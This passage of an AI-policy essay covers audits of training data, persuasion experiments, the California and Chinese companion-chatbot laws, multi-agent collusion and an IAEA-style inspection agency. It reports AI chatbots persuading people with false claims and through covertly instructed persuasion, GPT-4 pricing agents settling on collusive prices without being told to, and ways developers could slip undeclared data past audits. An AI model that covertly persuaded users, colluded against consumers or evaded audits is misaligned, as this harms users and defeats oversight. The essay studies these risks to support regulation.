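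Outsiders can prompt the finished model for evidence of what it was trained on. If it recites several pages of a novel, those pages were almost certainly in its training data, though they could have come from a fan site or another model's output. As developers use more AI-generated data, a company could truthfully say that it never copied the novel, even though it trained on text from a model that was trained on the novel. If the model doesn't recite the novel, that proves little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data and developers add filters to stop them reciting it.

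A regulator could start by requiring the developer to file a digital fingerprint of each dataset before training. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anybody alters a single character. Nobody else would need to see the data at that point. If a dispute arose later, auditors could recalculate the code to check whether the developer had edited the dataset since. They still wouldn't know whether the developer had trained the model on that dataset.

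In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described a way to check a developer's account of its training data. The developer saves copies of the weights throughout training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. An auditor picks two consecutive copies, trains the first on the declared data and compares the result with the second. A large difference suggests that the developer used different data. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers in slightly different ways.

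Repeating parts of the training takes a lot of computing for the certainty it gives. Suppose the developer divides training into 100 stretches and uses undeclared data in five. An auditor who repeats three stretches at random has a 14 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor must repeat 13 to have a better than even chance. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would occupy all 10,000 chips for nearly two weeks. A developer could also mix a small amount of undeclared text into every stretch and hope that its effect is too small to distinguish from the rounding differences.

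Claims that something is absent from the training data are the hardest to verify. A developer might say that it removed all personal data, or every paper on making viruses more dangerous. Software can search 15 trillion tokens for known names and phrases, but it will miss paraphrases and translations, and if just one token in a million comes from the forbidden material, the model has trained on 15 million tokens of it. Auditors may learn more from the engineers who assembled the data. The EU has opened a confidential channel for such people to report violations. It may be more useful for checking claims about data than claims about compute, because compute use leaves more evidence outside the company.

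## Rules for how AI systems deal with people and with each other

A regulator could know every chip and dataset used to build a chatbot and still not know whether it was making a lonely teenager more isolated. Interaction safety is the safety of exchanges between an AI system and its users, and between AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, for example by using a browser or a payment card.

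The phrase has no settled meaning in policy writing, and researchers often use similar terms more narrowly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, treat the subject mainly as a design problem and offer 14 principles for making agents usable and trustworthy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) focuses more on safety and sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of "human-agent interaction failure". Both terms cover dealings between people and agents, but not among agents.

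Interaction safety needs its own triggers because the possible harm grows with the number of users, how long they use the system and what an agent has permission to do. Training compute measures none of these, since it is the same whether a model suggests recipes to ten people or pays bills for ten million. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* finds that what users can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on both the model and how a company sets up the agent.

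### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Researchers have measured manipulation more carefully than most harms of this kind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, and rated the policy again. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

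| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them and still lost by 4.1 points.

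The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human speed and length, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. A company could therefore change how persuasive its chatbot is without training a new model. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

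In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though by then the human persuaders' effect was undetectable.

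Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit through an argument, which people rarely do with a chatbot at home. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. One group had an ordinary chatbot. Another had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third had the ordinary chatbot and a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

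Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21. The 1-point effect could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage it. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose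 chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The experiment could overstate or understate how persuasive chatbots can be. Few people hold firm views on basic income, which should have made persuasion easier, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade. A company that tried harder might persuade users more effectively, but it would risk losing customers. Even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

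The AI systems that beat the debaters would have crossed a capability threshold set at the level of a human expert, but such a threshold would indicate little about how many minds a chatbot changes. Suppose a service has 10 million users. A covert instruction that persuades 1 percent of them changes 100,000 minds. An open argument that persuades 21 percent of those who sit through it changes 42,000 if only one user in fifty does so. With 10,000 users, the same covert instruction would change 100.

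Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same prompts. Such an audit costs about the same for a small service as for a large one, so the number of users would be a reasonable trigger for requiring it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, so the largest services would exceed almost any threshold.

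### California's companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates how companion chatbots deal with each user, however many users they have. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) reproduces the text. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It can't offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

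An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The California State Assembly analysed an earlier version of the bill that would also have required regular third-party audits and restricted emotionally manipulative ways of keeping users engaged. Neither provision is in the final law. The word "knows" is another weakness, because an operator can avoid the duties towards minors by not learning its users' ages.

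California closed this gap in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot "coached" him, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Under the new law, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. The bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

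Adam's Law combines this fixed date with triggers that depend on what an operator does. An operator that allows children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. It must also submit to independent audits, offer parental controls and turn off the chatbot's long-term memory for children by default. An operator that identifies and excludes children avoids nearly all of these requirements. That will probably encourage some companies to exclude teenagers, who would then lose access to good chatbots as well as bad ones.

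### China's user-number trigger

China has a milestone trigger based on the number of users. Its Interim Measures on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction.

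Under China's interim measures on humanlike interactive AI services, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator when its service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The December 2025 draft, published by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, had the same thresholds. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, lists other triggers, including launching a service, changing it significantly through new technology, and discovering a risk to national security or the public interest.

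Suppose a companion app launches in August with a completed assessment and reaches 110,000 monthly users in December. The provider must assess it again. At launch the provider could only describe its plans for handling a suicidal user, but by December it has records of real emergencies and complaints, and knows its users' ages and how long they stay. The assessment must cover all of these, along with training data and protections for children and elderly people.

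This milestone rule is easy to apply because companies already count their users. But the measures set no deadline for the assessment after a service crosses the threshold, and they don't specify whether a company must add up the users of several similar apps. There is no higher threshold, so a service with 100 million users has the same assessment duty as one with 100,000. The provincial regulator reviews the reports on paper every year. If a company fails to carry out an assessment, the regulator can order one and inspect the company in person.

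The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation harms someone's life or health. Losing access to customers is a bigger threat, because regulators can suspend new registrations or order a service to stop, and app stores must check that an app has completed its assessment before listing it.

Many of the other duties apply from the first user, which is sensible because even small apps can have users in crisis. If one user in 10,000 reaches a crisis each month, an app with 100,000 users has ten crises a month, and an app with 5,000 users has one every two months. Whatever its size, a provider must intervene whenever it finds that a user's life is in danger, and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and it needs a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.

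The Chinese measures also set a milestone for each user, who gets a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Like California's three-hour reminder for minors, it is based on the length of a single session. Somebody who talks to a chatbot for 90 minutes, five times a day, spends seven and a half hours with it and never sees either reminder. A daily or weekly total would be a better measure of dependence.

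The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable people by a single standard. They would add users' mental condition as a criterion. This would direct help to the people most likely to need it, but companies would have to collect very sensitive information. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an official at a state standards institute said that China still needed supporting standards, so for now providers are partly deciding for themselves what makes a good assessment.

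### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Interactions between AI agents can go wrong even if each agent does what its owner wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides these failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but fail to achieve them together, as when two self-driving cars block an ambulance while both are trying to let it pass. In conflict, agents with different goals make things worse for everyone, for example by flooding a clinic with requests for the same few appointments. In collusion, agents cooperate when people would rather they competed.

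In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 would collude when setting prices for competing firms. The agents set prices over 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw the recent history of prices, sales and profits, wrote notes to itself and chose its next price. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them to collude.

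The standard version of this market has two firms and a product that costs 1 to make. Under full competition, the price would be about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92, and each firm's profit would be about 50% higher. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level. They charged more when their instructions stressed long-run profit than when the instructions also pointed out that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The researchers attributed the high prices partly to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

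A simulated market with two or three sellers is much simpler than a real one, where new firms can enter and customers can go elsewhere. But the experiment is still a problem for any trigger based on a single model, because the model was the same under both sets of instructions and an agent tested alone would only have looked good at setting prices.

Even very simple programs can cause problems when they interact. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times. Either rule would have been harmless against an ordinary competitor, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268 each round, an increase of about 27 percent. The price passed $23 million before anybody stepped in.

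### Duties for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, covers agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier would let a website or another agent check who operates an agent and whom to contact if it misbehaves. The natural trigger for requiring one is the first time an agent acts on a system that belongs to somebody else, since a single anonymous agent can do damage there. California and China require companion services to tell people that they are talking to AI, but a duty to identify an agent to other agents is only a proposal. One objection is that a permanent identifier could let websites track the agent's owner. To protect privacy, the identifier could name the company and leave out the customer unless there is a dispute.

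An activity log records what an agent did, when and on whose instructions. It should start when the agent first gets permission to act outside the conversation, because nobody can reconstruct the record afterwards. China's measures already require companion services to keep network logs, and the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems from December 2027. Neither rule covers agents in general.

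Limits on an agent's permissions should depend on how much harm it could do and whether anyone could undo that harm. Many companies instead ask users to approve actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that every method now in use makes users choose between weaker security and more effort. Somebody who receives 40 requests a day will probably stop reading them. A spending limit takes less effort, since the agent can buy milk freely but needs approval for a flight. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment.

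Group tests would put many agents into a simulated market or network to find failures that don't appear when each agent runs alone. A suitable trigger for these tests is the number of agents in one marketplace, or their share of its transactions. An agent's developer may not know that number, so the duty to test would fit the marketplace's operator better. The operator would need identifiers to count the agents, which is a good reason to introduce identifiers first.

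### One chatbot at three milestones

Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot in California and China, and uses the same model throughout. In March the chatbot reaches 100,000 monthly users in China. In July, when it has 200,000 users in total, the company lets it spend up to $50 a day for each user without asking. By November it is trading on an online marketplace with 5,000 agents.

| Milestone | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
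|---|---|---|
| First user | Disclose that it is AI, and respond to signs of suicide | Law in California and China |
| First child allowed to use it | Special protections for minors | Law in China; California's fuller rules mostly start in July 2027 |
| 100,000 monthly users | Safety assessment | Law in China |
| 100,000 monthly users | Outside audit for covert persuasion | Proposed, but without a user threshold |
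| First power to spend money | Activity log | Law for some systems, proposed for agents in general |
| First power to spend money | Limits per user and for the whole service | Proposed |
| First purchase from another company's system | Agent identifier | Proposed |
| 1,000 agents on one marketplace | Tests in groups | Proposed; the number is only an illustration |

The July change looks small to each customer, who can lose $50 a day, but the possible loss across the whole service is 200,000 × $50 = $10 million a day. The company would also need a total limit, with an automatic stop if spending suddenly rises across many accounts.

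In November the marketplace can't test every pair of agents, because 5,000 agents make about 12.5 million pairs. It could run a few hundred agents in a simulated market and check whether prices settle well above the competitive level. It should also find out how many agents use the same model. Suppose 3,000 do, and each has a one in 1,000 chance a day of falling for a fake discount. If their mistakes are independent, about three agents are fooled each day, and the marketplace can refund the customers. If they all share the same weakness, nothing happens on most days, but about once in three years all 3,000 are fooled together. Logs from ordinary days wouldn't show this weakness, so the simulation would have to include fake discounts.

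## An inspection agency on the model of the IAEA

A company that sells the same chatbot in California and China has to satisfy both governments, but neither government can inspect the other's developers. This matters more for frontier models. If the United States made its companies wait 60 days before using a new model for research, it would want to know whether Chinese companies were waiting too, and China would want the same assurance about American companies. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control will fail, as nuclear disarmament would, without a way to check whether promises are kept. Many proposals would give this job to an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA.

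### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material, and its plants keep accounts of what arrives, leaves or changes form. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships out 90, so it should have 530. If inspectors measure 527, the missing 3 kilograms may be a measurement error or dust in the pipes, or somebody may have taken them.

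Inspectors don't measure everything. If a store holds N containers and a thief would have to empty d of them to get enough for a bomb, inspectors who accept a probability β of missing the theft need to check roughly

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

A thief who wants 8 kilograms from a store of 400 containers, each holding 2 kilograms, must empty four. Inspectors must check about 175 containers to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty one.

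Cameras and seals monitor nuclear material between visits. If a seal is intact, inspectors can usually trust the earlier measurement. Inspectors depend heavily on these devices at large plants because accounting alone isn't precise enough. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs.

Inspecting declared sites does not reveal sites that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at the same locations as its declared facilities. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work.

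Inspectors report a suspected breach through the Director General to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The process can take years. An opposition group revealed undeclared nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

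### Thresholds in the nuclear system

IAEA safeguards already use technical thresholds. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. Each type of material also has a detection time, which depends on how quickly a state could turn it into weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detect a diversion within |
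|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Plutonium metal could be made into a weapon within days or weeks, while low-enriched uranium needs months of further enrichment. The IAEA now adapts its inspections to each country but still plans them around these figures.

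IAEA safeguards also include something close to a milestone trigger. Roughly a hundred states with very little nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most routine inspection duties until the state acquires more material or prepares to operate a nuclear facility. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol at the end of 2024, ahead of starting its first research reactor.

The 8-kilogram figure is old and disputed. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled state would need much less. The IAEA's figure allows for losses in manufacturing. Lowering it would make inspections more expensive. With a threshold of 4 kilograms, the thief in the example would have to empty only two containers, so inspectors would have to check about 274 instead of 175.

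### The Milestones Approach

The IAEA also uses milestones to guide countries that want nuclear power for the first time. Its Milestones Approach, first published in 2007, has three phases, and a country moves to the next one when it is ready.

| Phase | What the country does | Milestone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studies whether it wants nuclear power and what this would involve | Ready to make an informed commitment |
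| 2 | Sets up laws, a regulator and an organisation to own the plant | Ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract |
| 3 | Builds the plant and trains its operators | Ready to commission and operate it |

In each phase, the country reviews 19 subjects, including funding, staff, security and waste. It can invite an IAEA team to check its assessment. The IAEA estimates that the whole process will take 10 to 15 years, but this is not a deadline.

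The United Arab Emirates published its nuclear policy in 2008 and planned to start its first reactor in 2017. The company running the plant postponed the start, partly to give its staff more time to prepare, and the regulator did not license the reactor until February 2020. The reactor was built well before then, so a law with a fixed start date would have pressured the regulator to approve an operator that wasn't ready.

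An AI version could apply to countries that want to host very large clusters of chips. A country might first need a law on frontier models, then a regulator with technical staff and a register of chips, and finally proof that the regulator could stop a training run. These milestones would measure a government's readiness, whereas a capability threshold measures what a model can do. A country can't acquire a nuclear power station without planning for it, but a developer may train a dangerous model before the country has a regulator. The approach also wouldn't help much with the United States and China, which already have frontier developers.

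### Counting chips instead of plutonium

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the IAEA's tools with what AI oversight would need. Most proposals start by substituting advanced chips for plutonium and uranium, since chips are also scarce, physical and hard to make.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI equivalent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Declared material | Register of advanced chips | Good: makers can number every chip |
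| Material accounts | Records of what the chips computed | Fair: the records contain secrets |
| Significant quantity | Enough chips for a run above the compute threshold | Fair, while compute remains a guide to danger |
| Detection time | Less than the length of a training run | Difficult |
| Seals and cameras | Chips and cases that show tampering | Promising, but the hardware isn't ready |
| Missing material | Copied weights | None: nothing is missing after a copy |

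The number of chips in a "significant quantity" depends on how long a developer has to use them:

N = C / (p × u × t)

C is the compute threshold, p is the chip's peak speed, u is the share of that speed that training achieves, and t is the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, the chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, or about 10<sup>21</sup> in a month. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in one month therefore needs roughly 100,000 H100s.

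The H100 dates from 2022. Nvidia's B200, which data centres now use widely, performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A developer therefore needs fewer than half as many B200s as H100s for the same computing power at the same numerical precision.

| Time available for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | H100 chips | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 43,000 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 14,000 |
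| 1 year | 7,900 | 3,500 |

For a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, every number is ten times smaller. If the developer trains with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the B200 runs about twice as fast and the 30-day figure drops to roughly 21,000 chips. An agreement would therefore have to specify the precision, and officials would have to update the table for each new generation of chips.

Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb whether a state keeps it for a week or a year, but a small cluster of chips can do the work of a large one if it runs for longer. An agency would have to know how many chips a country had, how long each had been running, and what it had been used for.

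Suppose a country has 100 declared clusters of 10,000 B200s each, and a developer could link several of them for one run. Finishing a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a month would take five clusters. If a visit always revealed a forbidden run, then by the sampling formula inspectors would have to visit 37 clusters that month for a 90 percent chance of finding it. With a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, one cluster would be enough for a forbidden run, and inspectors would have to visit 90.

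Timing the inspections is harder still. If inspectors arrive on a random day once every 90 days, they have a one in three chance of being there during a 30-day run. A cluster of 100,000 B200s would finish the run in 13 days, making a visit during training even less likely. Sealed logs would let inspectors discover the run afterwards, but by then the model would exist and its owner could have copied it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that such late discovery gives governments information but no warning. It proposes having chips report on their work during training, with a quick procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

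### An agency backed by chip controls

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes an International AI Agency with the same three tasks as the IAEA. It would set safety and security standards, monitor whether developers met them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. He thinks it could grow in five phases:

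1. National AI safety institutes test the newest frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods.
3. Governments turn these methods into common standards at AI summits.
4. The new agency begins to check compliance, at first by comparing published documents and later by remote monitoring.
5. Inspectors try out audits of the largest data centres.

A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to cooperate. Members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met the agency's standards, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts nuclear exports to states without safeguards. Members would start with a register of chips, then add random audits and security features on the chips, and only then withhold chips from states outside the system.

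Belfield notes that the AI chip trade would be easier to control than nuclear trade. The sensitive goods on the nuclear export list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register. Only about one in 400,000 chips is a top AI chip, so controls wouldn't affect most of the electronics industry. A country can't easily stockpile chips to escape a future ban, because they soon become outdated.

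Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Britain's voluntary tests of American models fit his first phase, but the American institute has said nothing about its research, which makes the second phase harder.

Belfield wrote that his plan depended on frontier models needing ever more compute, and that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. The low training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that this has at least partly happened. A lower threshold would keep the scheme workable for a while but would require many more inspections.

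### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would inspect national regulators and certify that a country's laws and enforcement met minimum standards. National regulators would oversee companies, but a country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor them instead. The scheme would exclude military AI.

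An international agency could audit national AI regulators, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' aviation authorities. This approach also draws on the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. International inspectors wouldn't have to enter companies such as Anthropic or DeepSeek, so there would be less risk of them taking secrets back to their own countries.

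| | IAEA | Belfield's agency | Trager and colleagues' organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Nuclear material and sites | Developers and large data centres | National laws and regulators |
| Who enters the site | International inspectors | Perhaps international auditors, after remote checks | National regulators |
| Main penalty | Report to the Security Council | Loss of access to the best chips | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |

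Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. A country that refused to punish a large trading partner would then risk losing its own certification.

The import ban looks much harder to apply now than in 2023. Companies use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, so a car could contain code from an uncertified country's model without the carmaker knowing. A ban on the AI services themselves would be easier to enforce. A certificate also gives less assurance than an inspection, because a national regulator would be unreliable if its government secretly wanted the country's leading developer to break the rules.

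### Whether restraint is rational

Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the second part of their proposal for the legal site Just Security, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The two claims depend on each other because restraint is much easier to choose if each side can check the other.

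Whether a country expects to gain from cheating depends on how likely its rival is to comply. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If the rival complies with probability p, restraint has an expected value of 3p and racing has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is the better choice if p is above one half. Inspections help by making each side more confident that the other is complying.

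Now suppose racing alone is worth 4, because the winner would gain a lasting advantage. Racing is then worth 3p + 1, which is always more than the 3p that restraint is worth, so trust isn't enough to produce restraint. Inspections could still work if they caught cheating early enough for the rival to start racing too. If they did so with probability q, cheating on a rival that was otherwise complying would be worth 4 − 3q. Restraint would be better if q were above one third.

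Daley makes a similar argument without the numbers: a country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, and verification can't create a shared interest that doesn't exist. He therefore examines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor training runs above a certain size but could still carry them out.

American sceptics doubt that China would comply with a treaty. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In the paper's view, courts would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. This is a strong argument against a treaty without inspections, but inspections would weaken it.

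*Local detours on a narrow path* points out that IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside Chinese nuclear officials, even though those officials answer to Party-led ministries. But the NPT recognises China, the United States and three other countries as nuclear-weapon states, so they need not accept comprehensive safeguards and instead volunteer some of their civilian facilities for inspection. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, have therefore never accepted from the IAEA the kind of inspection that an AI agency would need to carry out there.

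### The official calls of 2026

UN members met in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss AI governance. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called this their first meeting dedicated to the subject. Leaders made more specific requests in the autumn.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' appeal of 21 September, comes closest to proposing an inspection agency. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A milestone would therefore trigger an international meeting, but the appeal doesn't specify who would declare that a threshold had been crossed or what the meeting could decide.

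Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at first, a 21st country had joined by the next day, and the total has since reached 29. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The list also looks short of countries important to chip controls. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as home to the companies that matter most in making AI chips, and only the Netherlands was among the first signatories.

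British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement, the planned Manchester compact, during his country's coming presidency of the G20. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact there could include the countries missing from the September appeal. But the group decides by consensus and has no inspectors, and a text acceptable to all its members may contain little that inspectors could check.

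France chose to work with a smaller group of countries and with companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contain the same commitment to building safe and widely available AI. The text adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

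Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. This date trigger may help diplomats get started, though a Secretary-General's deadline doesn't bind anyone.

An agency without the United States and China could still write standards and train inspectors, but it would have few frontier developers to inspect. Researchers outside government have done some work on the missing agreement between the two countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines what the two countries could and couldn't verify, and argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which they cooperate.

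### Copying and better algorithms

The theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium will eventually show up as a shortfall in the accounts, but the theft of a model won't, because the thief takes a copy and the developer still has the original. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That fits on a portable drive, and no inspector could search every drive in a country.

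Belfield replies that making a model is a physical process, even if the finished model is intangible. A large training run needs buildings, power and thousands of chips, so inspectors can watch it before there is anything to copy. This is a good answer for new models, but it doesn't help with weights that a company has already published. Any agreement would also have to cover security against theft, because a country could obey every limit on training and still steal its rival's model.

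Better algorithms are a more serious problem. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends largely on physics, and the IAEA has kept its figure for decades. If training methods improve 2.5 times a year, a run that needs 43,000 B200s today would need about 2,700 in three years to produce an equally capable model, or even fewer chips of a newer model. Lowering the threshold to keep pace would bring in more ordinary data centres over time. Daley accepts that training compute is only a temporary measure but defends it for now because a large run is visible before the model is finished.

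The drafters could at least make the threshold easy to change. The NPT doesn't contain the 8-kilogram figure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the NPT left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. An AI treaty could put its numbers in an annex, with a formula that lowers the compute threshold every year unless members vote to stop it.

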